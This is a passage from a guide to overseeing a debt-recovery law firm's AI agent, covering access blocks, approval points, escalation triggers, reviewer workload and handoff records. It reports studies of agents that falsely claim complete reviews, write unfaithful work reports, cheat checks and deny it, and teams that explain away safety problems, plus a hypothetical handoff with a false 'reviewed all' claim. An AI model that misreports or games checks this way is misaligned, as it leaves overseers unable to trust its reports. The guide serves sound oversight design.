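A technical block would prevent the agent from filing a claim until a solicitor approves it. If the firm only wrote "never file a claim until a solicitor approves it" in the agent's instructions, the agent would probably comply most of the time, but it might misunderstand what counts as approval or treat a sentence in a debtor's email as permission.

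To prevent the agent from submitting a claim without approval, the firm gives it no login that can do so. The agent puts the finished form in a holding area, and a separate program with access to the court portal submits it only after a solicitor approves it from their own account. The approval should apply only to that exact version, so that any later edit by the agent cancels it. The firm must also close other routes to submission. IMDA notes that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything a person could do there, so the holding area achieves little if the agent can open the portal and use a saved password.

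IMDA generally prefers access controls to prompts, especially for higher-risk actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes an architecture based on the same principle. Software outside the agent enforces the limits, without relying on "any individual agent's self-restraint". A prototype shows that the main mechanisms can be built, but not how well they work in a law office.

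Blocks are good at enforcing limits that software can measure. In another of IMDA's examples, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, and the hardware stops any action outside the authorised limits. A similar ceiling on transfers of client money would limit a law firm's losses, but it wouldn't stop a payment of the right amount to the wrong client.

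Software has more trouble recognising legal judgement, so the firm needs a definition of a standard letter that a program can test. The agent may send a letter without approval only if it uses a solicitor-approved template, fills the blanks from the matter record and sends the letter to the debtor's address on file. If the agent adds a sentence of its own, the letter goes to the review queue.

### The firm's 300 outgoing documents

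Under that definition, a solicitor approves all 100 filings and substantive letters each week, and the software holds each one until it is approved. The 200 standard letters go out without individual approval, and a solicitor checks a sample. Most of the agent's internal steps need only a log entry.

Whether the firm may sample the letters depends on where it practises. It has a reasonable case in England, where gunnercooke's *What the Court of Appeal's Mazur Decision Means for Litigation Practitioners* gives straightforward debt recovery as an example of work that may need less control. Its case is weaker in California, and New Jersey appears to prohibit sampling. *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (McNulty, 2014), a federal judgment about a debt-collection law firm, quotes a joint opinion from two of New Jersey's professional committees. They considered it misconduct for a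 lawyer to let office staff send collection letters unless the lawyer had individually reviewed the file, made appropriate inquiries and exercised professional judgement. They seem unlikely to be more lenient if an agent sent the letters. A New Jersey firm would have to move all 200 letters into the approval column, and its lawyers would have to open each file as well as read the letter.

### A standard letter to a debtor who is ill

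Suppose a self-employed florist owes one of the firm's clients £1,900. She replies to the first reminder, saying she has started cancer treatment and closed the shop for now. She doesn't dispute the debt. The second reminder is due the next day.

According to the answers in the table, the agent may send the letter because the wording is standard, the sum is correct and no rule requires a solicitor to approve it. A later sample might include the letter, but the recipient would have read it by then.

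The table gives the wrong result here because it classifies the action by whether the *letter* involves legal judgement. The judgement lies in deciding to send it to this person now. A solicitor might pause the matter, ask the client about giving her more time, find out whether someone else is dealing with her affairs, or send the reminder unchanged. Two competent solicitors could disagree about which to do, so the action needs approval.

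Listing illness as an exception would cover the florist, but not a debtor who writes that her husband has died or her shop has flooded. Pressler, the law firm in the New Jersey case, had such a list. According to McNulty, its software checked whether a debtor was dead, bankrupt or represented by a lawyer, and staff looked for a "dispute" code on the account. These checks find only what someone thought to record. An agent can read the florist's email and may well recognise that it matters, but the firm can't be sure it will.

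A cruder but more dependable block treats the next letter as no longer standard if the debtor has written since the last one, and holds it until a solicitor has seen the reply. This also fits the SRA's expectation that unusual matters go to a supervisor, as reported in Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. The block will delay some letters over replies that say only "noted, thanks". The firm could exempt such replies later, once it has seen enough of them to know what the exemption would let through.

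### Should a lawyer approve everything?

The florist's case is a good argument for having a lawyer approve every outgoing document, because the firm sorted its letters in advance and misclassified one. A solicitor who saw each letter beside the latest correspondence would have had a chance to stop that one. Review is also a matter of honesty towards the recipient. CFPB's *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* summarises a brief in which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission argued that a lawyer who files a debt-collection claim without first meaningfully reviewing it deceives the debtor.

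But a lawyer had approved every claim in that case. Non-lawyers and software at Pressler prepared the documents, and a single lawyer checked each one on a screen and typed "GD", for "good", to sign it. According to McNulty, the lawyer reviewed 673 claims on the day in question and approved 663 of them. Computer records showed that the claim against Daniel Bock was open for four seconds. The judge did not object to the automation, but held that a four-second scan was not a reasonable review and that the firm had broken the federal law on debt collection. An appeal court sent the case back in 2016 to decide whether Bock had standing to sue, and the district court upheld its ruling the following year, as insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler returns court rules again* reported. The statute protects consumers and would not cover the flour debt, but the invented firm would have a very similar arrangement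 if it sent everything to two solicitors.

IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate doesn't by itself prove that a reviewer is careless. Pressler's lawyer might have rejected only ten claims because the earlier checks had removed most of the bad ones. The four seconds are much stronger evidence that the lawyer was careless.

Anthropic tested this problem with 1,053 paid testers, who used its programming agent and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a solicitor signing a claim. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval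 with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Neither point readily explains why people did so much worse later in a session. That decline should worry a firm planning to send two people 300 documents a week for approval.

Approving everything therefore makes sense only if solicitors read the last letter of the day about as carefully as the first. If the firm approves less, it relies on having sorted its actions correctly, and the florist example shows that it may have sorted some wrongly. This firm can reduce the risk of wrong sorting more easily than the risk of careless reading, because it can tighten the definition of a standard letter each time one goes wrong, but it can't make a tired solicitor more attentive by sending more requests.

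Fewer approvals won't help if the reviewer cannot follow what the agent did. A 2026 opinion article on Mondaq argues that human approval no longer ensures safety for the most complex and consequential agents, because they work too fast and on too much data for anyone to understand them in time. Debt recovery is far less complicated, but the same test applies. If a solicitor can't tell from the file how the agent arrived at £6,400, the firm should take that calculation away from the agent until someone can.

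## Setting the points at which an agent must stop and ask

Approval points cover steps that a firm can list in advance, but the florist's case needed a solicitor's attention because her email saying she had started cancer treatment made a routine reminder unsuitable. An escalation trigger is the condition that makes an agent stop in a case like hers. The debt-recovery firm needs triggers that catch her email and the café company's bank confirmation, but not so many that its two solicitors stop reading escalations carefully.

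### Six kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a *fixed rule* that software can test, such as stopping when a claim exceeds £10,000 or when a debtor's email contains the word "dispute". It works the same way every time, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. A rule that looks for "dispute" misses the debtor who writes "we sorted this out with Karen in March" and stops the agent for the one who writes "no dispute from us, paying Friday". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends fixed rules for exact violations and a model's judgement for cases that depend on context. That would suit the debt firm, though Jarmak took this division from one practitioner's account and knows of no measurements that test it.

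An agent should also stop when it lacks *information* it needs. If the flour supplier's invoice shows no due date, the agent can't tell when interest starts to run. But language models readily fill such a gap with a plausible term, such as 30 days, and then nothing appears to be missing. The firm can require the agent to record the document and page each date and sum came from, and have separate software stop the matter if an entry has no source.

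With *stated confidence*, the agent rates how sure it is that the café company's email is a routine refusal to pay, and stops if the rating is too low. This fails whenever the agent rates a wrong judgment highly, which happens often enough to need a fuller discussion below.

The firm can also run *two checks and stop if they disagree*. A small program might work out the balance from the client's bank records while the agent works it out from the correspondence. If one arrives at £4,400 and the other at £6,400, a solicitor should look. But two checks that draw on the same faulty record will agree on the same wrong answer. Checks on matters of judgement, by contrast, can disagree too often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 actions by a coding agent while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer marked 45 actions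 as safe and the pragmatic one marked 87, so they disagreed about at least a third of the actions. A law firm that paired two such checks would spend much of its time resolving disagreements caused by different attitudes to risk.

An *unusual matter* might be the firm's first debtor in Scotland, which has its own courts and procedure. Software can compare each new matter with past ones and stop if the new one looks too different. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested such a trigger on a model that predicted when river water would be too warm for salmon. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, the trigger flagged every case. Similarly, if a debt firm took on its first landlord as a client, the trigger could send every rent claim to a solicitor without showing which to read first. The trigger also misses matters that look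 ordinary but need a new answer, for example because the law has changed.

Finally, a *near deadline* can trigger a stop. The agent might stop and ask five working days before a court deadline if nobody has decided what to file. This fails if the agent misread the date, or if a part-time solicitor needs more time to act.

Research on customer service also suggests that timing matters. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, ran a randomised experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. When software escalated a chat because of a technical problem, the people who took over from the AI preserved the quality of service. They did less well when it escalated because the customer was already frustrated, and they put in less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Workers limited the damage better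 when they chose to step in themselves, before the customer's mood had become hard to change. Shoppers' ratings are very different from legal outcomes, but a firm would be wise to have its agent stop at a debtor's first complaint rather than after repeated angry emails.

Most firms will want several triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that stops the agent if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Because any one of these conditions is enough to stop the agent, high confidence can't cancel out a serious risk, and each trigger the firm adds can only increase the number of stops.

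### Why stated confidence is a weak trigger

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) gives good reason to distrust confidence thresholds, even though they spare people from listing what might go wrong. The researchers put 60 scenarios, mostly about Indian contract law, to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI, and asked for a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Of each tool's 60 answers, 31.7% of Meta AI's were wrong despite a score of at least 9, compared with 15.0% of Perplexity's and 6.7% of ChatGPT's.

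Their figures also show what would have happened if each chatbot had stopped to ask whenever its confidence fell below 9.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers out of 60 | Wrong with confidence of 9 or more | Errors that the stop would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 0 |

The trigger would not have caught any of Meta AI's mistakes. All three chatbots did worst on ten scenarios about a recent change in the law, scoring between five and seven out of ten. In one, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for remedying a breach, although the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. An agent that made this kind of mistake with full confidence would send a letter with the wrong deadline.

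John and colleagues tested consumer chatbots answering questions, not agents handling matters. They also told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which they acknowledge may have raised the chatbots' confidence. A firm that tells its agent to act as an experienced debt-recovery solicitor might raise the agent's confidence in much the same way.

Models can be overconfident outside law too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed widely in how accurate they had to be before they would act. Some were as likely to act as to escalate when they were only about 54% accurate, while others still escalated most decisions at 90%. Neither a model's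 size nor its family predicted this threshold. A firm's agent may therefore stop to ask much more or less often after a supplier replaces its model, even if the firm changes no settings.

The same experiments offer a partial remedy. The researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to treat a wrong answer as four times as bad as escalating and let it reason for longer. Its share of correct decisions about whether to escalate rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. They also trained another model to work out the expected loss step by step. Its decisions were almost all correct when they gave it its likely accuracy, but only about 84% were correct when they didn't, because it made up the figure. An agent can therefore apply this kind of rule well, but the firm has to supply the error rate from its own files.

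A model's confidence can still be useful if someone has checked it against results. In the river study, a simple rule based on the model's probability led to lower costs than a more elaborate estimate of where the model would go wrong. But Yu and colleagues could compare those probabilities with years of measured water temperatures. A score that a chatbot writes beneath a legal opinion has no such record to check it against, though a firm could build one by tracking how often its solicitors correct the agent at each level of confidence.

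An agent may also be right to be confident about a matter that a person should see anyway. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a health-care system in which AI agents playing nurses, doctors and specialists assess a case and can pass it up to a higher tier or to a human. Each agent rates the risk and states its confidence in that rating. The system tended to ask for human review when confidence was higher, and confidence above 0.90 mostly went with cases that the agents had rated as high or critical risk. An agent can be certain that a case is dangerous, so a rule that stopped only for low confidence would have let those cases through.

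Six doctors reviewed the system's handling of 20 triage cases. They agreed moderately on how necessary human review had been, but hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. The study by Kim and colleagues is therefore better evidence of when the system asked for help than of whether it asked at the right times. Its distinction between confidence and risk still applies to law. If an agent is 99% sure that the florist is seriously ill, it has a reason to stop and ask.

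### When several agents share a matter

If a firm uses separate agents for intake, drafting and filing, a trigger to stop and ask can fail because each agent treats the problem as another agent's responsibility.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In each comparison, all the agents ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had targets for catching cases and for cost, and could not meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gap was about five points or less. On a different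 task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Because the gap varied by model and task, a firm can't judge how a team will behave by testing one agent alone.

Agents in teams tested the finished program less often. When they found that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or say that another agent should deal with it. These differences statistically accounted for about 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less in the news task.

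One remedy the researchers tried closely resembled an ordinary escalation rule, requiring any programmer with a safety concern to report it to the manager. Neither this rule nor having agents review each other's work closed the gap in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what the whole system had to achieve for safety, and to make one agent responsible for achieving it, with power to change any part of the work.

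Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and only on software and consulting tasks, but agents could fail to deal with the café company's email in the same way. The drafting agent might read the bank's confirmation, treat the sum as settled by the intake agent, and carry on with £6,400. A firm that uses several agents should make one of them responsible for checking the whole matter before anything leaves the office, with the power to stop work and pass the matter to a named solicitor.

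### A formula for when to escalate

A stop costs time, so the firm needs a way to decide whether it is worth making. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the agent has made an error
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches the error
- *L*, the loss if the error goes through
- *c*, the cost of the review

If the agent carries on, the expected loss is p × L. If a solicitor reviews the matter, the firm pays c, and the error still goes through whenever the solicitor misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is the cheaper choice when

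**p × d × L > c**

Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of matters of a certain kind, and solicitors catch 70% of its errors when they review its work. The firm would have to measure that catch rate by testing solicitors on known mistakes. A review takes eight minutes at £180 an hour, which is £24. If an error would cost £5,000, a review saves an average of 2% × 70% × £5,000, or £70, so the agent should escalate. If an error would cost £200, a review saves only £2.80 on average, so the agent should proceed without one. The break-even point is an error costing about £1,700.

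A good trigger picks out the matters where the agent is more likely than usual to be wrong. At an error rate of 2%, a possible loss of £200 does not justify a review. But if the debtor has attached proof of payment, and the agent gets 20% of such matters wrong, the expected saving from a review rises to £28 and the agent should stop and ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a version without d, which assumes that the human is always right. Using that version would lower the balancing point to £1,200 and send the solicitors some matters that cost more to review than the review saves. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns agents that pass work to a more senior agent, includes the senior agent's reliability, and the case for asking weakens as that reliability falls.

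Reviewers also introduce errors, which Yu and colleagues include in their version of the rule. A solicitor in a hurry might change a figure that was right. If that happened on 1% of the matters the agent had got right, again at a loss of £5,000 each, it would cost an average of £49 per matter reviewed. The £70 saving would shrink to £21, less than the £24 cost of the review. This matters more as the agent becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors for the reviewer to catch and more correct answers they might change by mistake.

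### Why professional duties limit the sum

A firm can't use this calculation to skip a review that a rule requires, such as a California lawyer's approval of a court filing, even if the result is £2.80. It can use the calculation to add reviews beyond those the rules require.

A firm that counts only its own losses when deciding what to review will review too little, because it pays for the review while the client and the debtor bear much of the harm from an error. The reminder to the florist might cost the firm nothing and still harm her. Some duties cannot sensibly be given a monetary value, such as a solicitor's duty not to mislead a court, which is the same for a £200 debt as for a £5,000 one.

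When an error could repeat, the firm should set L to the total loss across all the repeats. A £200 mistake in one letter doesn't justify a £24 review, but a change to the template behind all 200 standard letters could put that mistake in every one, so L for that change should be £40,000.

### Fitting the reviews into twenty hours

The formula assumes that a solicitor is free to do the review. The invented firm has 20 hours of solicitors' time a week for review. Suppose it cautiously requires approval of all 300 outgoing documents, at three minutes each, and its triggers produce 150 escalations, at eight minutes each. This would take 35 hours a week, and the escalations alone would use all 20 available hours.

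| Work | Minutes each | Approving everything | After a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for approval | 3 | 300 (15 hours) | 100 (5 hours) |
| Escalations | 8 | 150 (20 hours) | 100 (13.3 hours) |
| Sampled standard letters | 3 | None | 10 (0.5 hours) |
| **Total** | | **35 hours** | **About 19 hours** |

If the solicitors did 35 hours of work in 20, they would have less than two minutes for each document and less than five for each escalation. Turan simulated a reviewer who is reliable for a certain number of reviews and then tires. When that number was 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through if the software escalated everything, but only 22% if it escalated 72% of actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it can't show that they do. But the assumption is reasonable, because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went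 on.

In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the software escalated most of the harmless actions too, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time after only 50 harmless actions. A debtor who sends many emails could tire a reviewer in the same way without meaning to, so the firm should combine twenty emails on one matter into a single escalation.

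The cut in the table reduces the work to about 19 hours. The solicitors approve only the 100 filings and substantive letters, read ten of the 200 standard letters, and receive 50 fewer escalations. But if 2% of standard letters contain an error, about four of the 190 unread letters will be wrong each week. If the agent is wrong on 5% of the matters it no longer escalates, that adds two or three more mistakes. Solicitors who caught 70% of errors would have stopped four or five of these mistakes a week, although solicitors with 35 hours of work to do in 20 hours would probably have caught fewer.

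The harm from these errors depends on which 50 escalations the firm gives up. Yu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of reviews, it is best to rank cases by how much each review is expected to save and start from the top. The firm should therefore drop the escalations with the least at stake, such as replies that say only "noted, thanks", rather than drop escalations because they arrive late on a Friday. It must keep any that a professional duty requires, whatever their rank.

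The sample of ten letters can easily miss errors in the unread ones. If 2% of letters are wrong, it has only an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong letter. Jarmak advises including in the sample the kinds of case where the triggers are most likely to fail, which here might mean letters to debtors who have recently telephoned.

### Slowing the agent down

The other remedy is to give the agent less work. At about 57% of its present pace, it would produce roughly 170 documents and 86 escalations a week, and the solicitors could review all of them within their 20 hours. Clients would wait longer for their money and the firm would earn less, but the firm could keep all its checks. Firms may be reluctant to do this because speed is much of the reason for buying an agent. Otherwise, according to Jarmak, output grows until reviewers skim, the queue stalls or the team weakens the checks.

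Even after the cut in escalations, the firm has a good reason to slow the agent a little. When its solicitors reviewed only filings and substantive letters, they could spend twelve minutes on each. With 100 escalations also in the queue, they have less than four minutes for each filing or letter, which is not long to compare a claim form with an invoice, a contract and a chain of emails. To give each filing or letter six minutes, the firm would have to cut escalations again, to about 70, or run the agent at about 84% of its present pace.

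A plan that uses 19 hours out of 20 also works only in an average week. If one solicitor takes a week's leave, the other has ten hours for almost 19 hours of work. That leaves nearly nine hours of reviews undone, and with only about an hour to spare in a normal week, the firm would need more than seven weeks to catch up. It would do better to run the agent at half pace until the solicitor returns.

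When the queue grows beyond, say, ten hours of reviews, the agent should stop opening matters and sending reminders, but continue to read incoming mail and check the calendar. The firm decides when to send a reminder or start a new claim, so these can wait unless the time limit for bringing the claim is close. The firm can't postpone a court's deadline, and the agent shouldn't delay reading debtors' emails, because one of them may give the firm a reason to stop a letter.

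## Handing work from the agent to a lawyer and back

When the café company's email stops the agent, the solicitor who takes over may not have looked at the flour debt for weeks. They will know only what the agent passes on and what they think to open. Dennis Kennedy, who worked in corporate law departments for years, borrows the term *handoff risk* from medicine and systems engineering to describe the danger of losing or distorting information as work moves between teams or tools.

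In Kennedy's example, a company's system classifies a contract request, picks a template, suggests wording from company policy, drafts the agreement and routes it for review. The agreement goes out with the wrong cap on liability. The draft looked fine, so the cause might be an outdated policy, a wrong tag that let the draft skip a second check, or the reviewer. Kennedy argues that supervision becomes "ceremonial" if the lawyer at the end doesn't understand why the system preferred one clause to another.

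This argument rests on experience, without data, and it is too strong for some errors. A solicitor with the bank's confirmation in front of them can see that £2,000 is missing from a balance without knowing how the agent works, but they can't see a document that the agent never passed on.

### From pause to resumption

The agent first has to pause everything that could act on the matter. If it stops work on a debt claim but leaves a reminder scheduled for the next morning, the reminder will still go out. The agent should keep reading incoming mail, though, because the debtor may write again.

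Next, the agent saves its state. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as working from a context, a running store of instructions and results that it updates after each step, sometimes by summarising what came before. If the firm saves only a summary, the agent may resume two days later with only "debtor disputes amount" and no record of the £2,000. The firm should also keep a list of every action the agent has completed outside the firm, with proof such as a court receipt number. Otherwise, an agent that stopped between sending a letter and logging it may send the letter again.

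The agent then assembles the handoff record, but ordinary software should attach the email that caused the agent to stop and everything that came with it. If the agent chose the documents, it could leave out an important one.

The record must name the decision needed. "Please review" leaves the solicitor to work out the question, and two solicitors may answer different questions. The record must also go to a specific person, because in a shared inbox each of the firm's two solicitors can reasonably assume that the other is handling it.

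The agent can also misread the solicitor's answer. "Fine, knock it off" could mean deducting £2,000 or dropping the claim, so the agent should restate the instruction in full and wait for the solicitor to confirm it. As with an approval, the answer should come from the solicitor's own account and apply only to the version of the record that they saw.

Finally, the agent resumes, and the facts may have changed while it waited. Suppose the solicitor receives the record on Tuesday, the café company pays the supplier another £1,500 on Wednesday, and the solicitor replies on Thursday that the firm should claim £4,400. An agent that carries on from where it stopped will claim £4,400 for a debt of £2,900. Programming agents make similar mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reported adding a fix to a set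 of proposed changes. The project had accepted those changes more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the accepted version didn't contain it.

Before acting on the solicitor's answer, the agent should therefore check the mail, the payments and the court calendar again. A deadline may have moved or become too close for the original plan. If anything relevant to the decision has changed, the answer lapses and the matter goes back to the solicitor. Other new emails should not cancel the answer, because a debtor who writes often could then keep the matter paused indefinitely.

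### A poor record and a good one

An agent might hand over the café company's dispute like this:

> Matter 212. Debtor disputes the amount. I have reviewed all the correspondence and the balance of £6,400 is correct. Approve to proceed?

A solicitor with sixty items waiting will probably approve it, because the wording of the question encourages a yes and nothing in the record points to the bank's confirmation. Suppose, too, that the agent read the email but never opened the fourth attachment, so its claim to have reviewed everything is false.

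A good record for the same dispute takes longer to read, but the solicitor can decide from it.

| Part of the record | Matter 212: flour supplier and café company |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | Recover £6,400 plus interest on invoice 1187. Stop if the debtor disputes the sum. |
| Work done | Emailed the letter before action on 21 April, asking for payment by 15 May. No claim started. |
| Work that failed | Could not trace the disputed payment. The firm's copy of the client's ledger ends on 28 February. |
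| Reason for stopping | On 12 May the debtor wrote that it had paid £2,000 on 17 March. |
| Sources | The debtor's email with all four attachments (the bank's confirmation is the fourth), the invoice, the contract, the letter before action and the ledger. |
| Decision required | Should the firm claim £4,400, with interest recalculated from 17 March, claim £6,400, or wait until the client says whether it received the £2,000? |
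| Person and deadline | Helen Marsh, by 4 p.m. on 14 May. The firm chose this date because the claim form is due for preparation on 18 May. The legal time limit for starting the claim is in January 2032. |
| If nobody answers | The agent sends nothing to the debtor and prepares no claim form. The item passes to Tom Reid. |

The line about failed work is the most useful. The ledger shows no payment in March because it stops in February, and the poor record's "correct" balance came from the same ledger. An agent that reports only its successes would leave out this gap.

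The deadline entry distinguishes a date the firm chose from one the law imposes, so Marsh can see that waiting a few days would do the client little harm. She would probably ask the client about the £2,000 first, since the confirmation the debtor supplied might relate to another invoice, and then reduce the claim to £4,400.

### Why the agent's account is not evidence

The false sentence in the poor record, "I have reviewed all the correspondence", is a common kind of error. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, such as a billing program's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. They asked each agent to report the scope of its review, and checked the report against a record of the files it had opened.

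In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent never opened at least one file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these runs and didn't mention the unopened files in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

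Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to demand thorough reading, and none involved legal work. An agent has less reason to skip documents in a debt file of a dozen, so the results are more worrying for a firm that asks an agent to read several hundred contracts.

In real programming work, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 agents' reports. Much of the work behind such claims was genuine. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong place. A legal agent could similarly draft a good letter and email it to an address the café company no longer uses. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported. In 679 cases, about 10% of the total, an agent misdescribed its own actions.

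An agent may also cheat by satisfying a check without doing the task behind it. The firm requires a document and page number for every figure, for example, but an agent could meet that rule by citing any page of the invoice. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests that includes one for this behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

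Gray Swan warns that even a low rate of cheating adds up, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If the debt firm's agent got ten chances a day, it would cheat about once every two and a half working weeks at a rate of 0.8%, and about six times a day at 62.8%.

These rates are a reason to choose a model carefully, but a firm can't use them to predict its own agent's behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating on a separate test by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, while Gray Swan's figure for the same model is 4.1%. Cheating also differs from false reporting, since an agent can take a shortcut and admit it, or work honestly and describe the work wrongly.

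Asking an agent whether it broke any rules is not a reliable way to find out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes questioning models that had tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises. The models did not consistently acknowledge the attempt, and they said it was wrong less than half the time.

A solicitor should therefore be able to go from each statement in the record to something the agent did not write.

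| Agent's statement | What the solicitor should be able to open |
|---|---|
| "I reviewed all the correspondence" | A log of the files the agent opened, and the original emails with their attachments |
| "I sent the letter on 21 April" | The message in the firm's sent mail, showing the address and the attached letter |
| "I filed the claim" | The court portal's receipt and the filed version of the form |
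| "The debtor has not paid" | The client's up-to-date bank record |

Software outside the agent should produce the log, and the agent should not have permission to edit it. Luo and Leon-Garcia place the logging in the software that passes the agent's requests to its tools, so each request is recorded whether or not the agent mentions it. A log can show that the agent opened the bank's confirmation, but not that it took account of the £2,000. In experiments by Smyth and colleagues, agents that had read every line needed to find a planted defect reported it only 83% of the time.

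Solicitors don't have time to read a long log for every escalation, but a second AI system could compare the log with the agent's report. Yang and colleagues built such a checker for programming work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. The same underlying model caught only 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. A law firm could use a similar tool to decide which statements to check first, but it would have to test the tool on its own files. Reports in which the tool flagged nothing could still contain false statements.

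### What hospitals have learned from shift changes

The strongest evidence on structured handoffs comes from medicine, where doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. Starmer (2014) led a study of I-PASS, a handoff method, at nine children's units in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

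The researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the method over the next six, and then measured for six more at the same time of year. Nurses searched patients' records and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors, who did not know which period an incident came from, then classified each one. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. The spoken handoff took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient.

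The study had no control group, so something else might have reduced the errors. Starmer's team thought this unlikely, partly because there was little change in harm that better handoffs could not have prevented. Still, three of the nine sites had no significant fall in errors, even though their handoffs also improved. Along with the form, the hospitals introduced workshops, practice sessions, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much the form contributed.

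Later results are mixed. AONL's *Hand-off tool reduces adverse events, study finds* (2022) describes a 47% fall in reported harm linked to handoffs after 32 hospitals adopted I-PASS, though that count depends on what staff chose to report. When six children's intensive-care units in Argentina introduced it in random order, handoffs became more complete but the rate of preventable harm stayed the same. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) concludes that I-PASS probably improves patients' outcomes, based mainly on evidence from teaching hospitals.

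A law firm can reasonably copy the content of the hospital handoffs. The solicitor needs to know how serious the matter is, what has happened, what remains to be done and what might change. Having the agent repeat an instruction back would catch a misreading of "knock it off" before the agent acted on it. But the firm can't assume the same improvement, because the hospitals trained doctors to talk to other doctors, who could ask questions and notice hesitation. Nobody has shown that a form completed by an agent and read alone by a solicitor has the same effect.

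A completed form is also less reliable when an agent fills it in. A tired doctor may leave the contingency plan blank, which at least warns the next doctor that something is missing, but a language model may fill the gap with something plausible. AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) notes that even among people, a standard format doesn't eliminate omissions. The debt firm should let the agent write "not known" and be slightly suspicious of a file with no unknowns.

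The firm could also bring back some of the conversation. Talking through each of its 100 weekly escalations for 2.5 minutes would take just over four of the 20 hours its solicitors have each week for all reviews, including filings and letters. The firm would do better to talk through only the matters where the solicitor has a question, and to have the agent answer by opening the document concerned.

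### Getting a correction back to the agent

Marsh confirms with the client that the £2,000 arrived and tells the agent to claim £4,400. If she corrects only the draft claim form, the matter record will still contain £6,400, and the agent may use that figure again in the particulars or the application for default judgment. She needs to correct the balance in the matter record, and the software should then mark as out of date every unsent document that used the old balance. The debtor already has a letter demanding £6,400, so someone must also write to correct it.

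The correction may not carry over to other matters. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the context of a single task from *retained state*, such as memory or settings, which an agent can keep from one task to the next without a change to the underlying model. An instruction that Marsh types into the flour matter is normally part of that matter's context. Unless someone saves it where the agent will consult it later, the agent can make the same mistake on the next matter.

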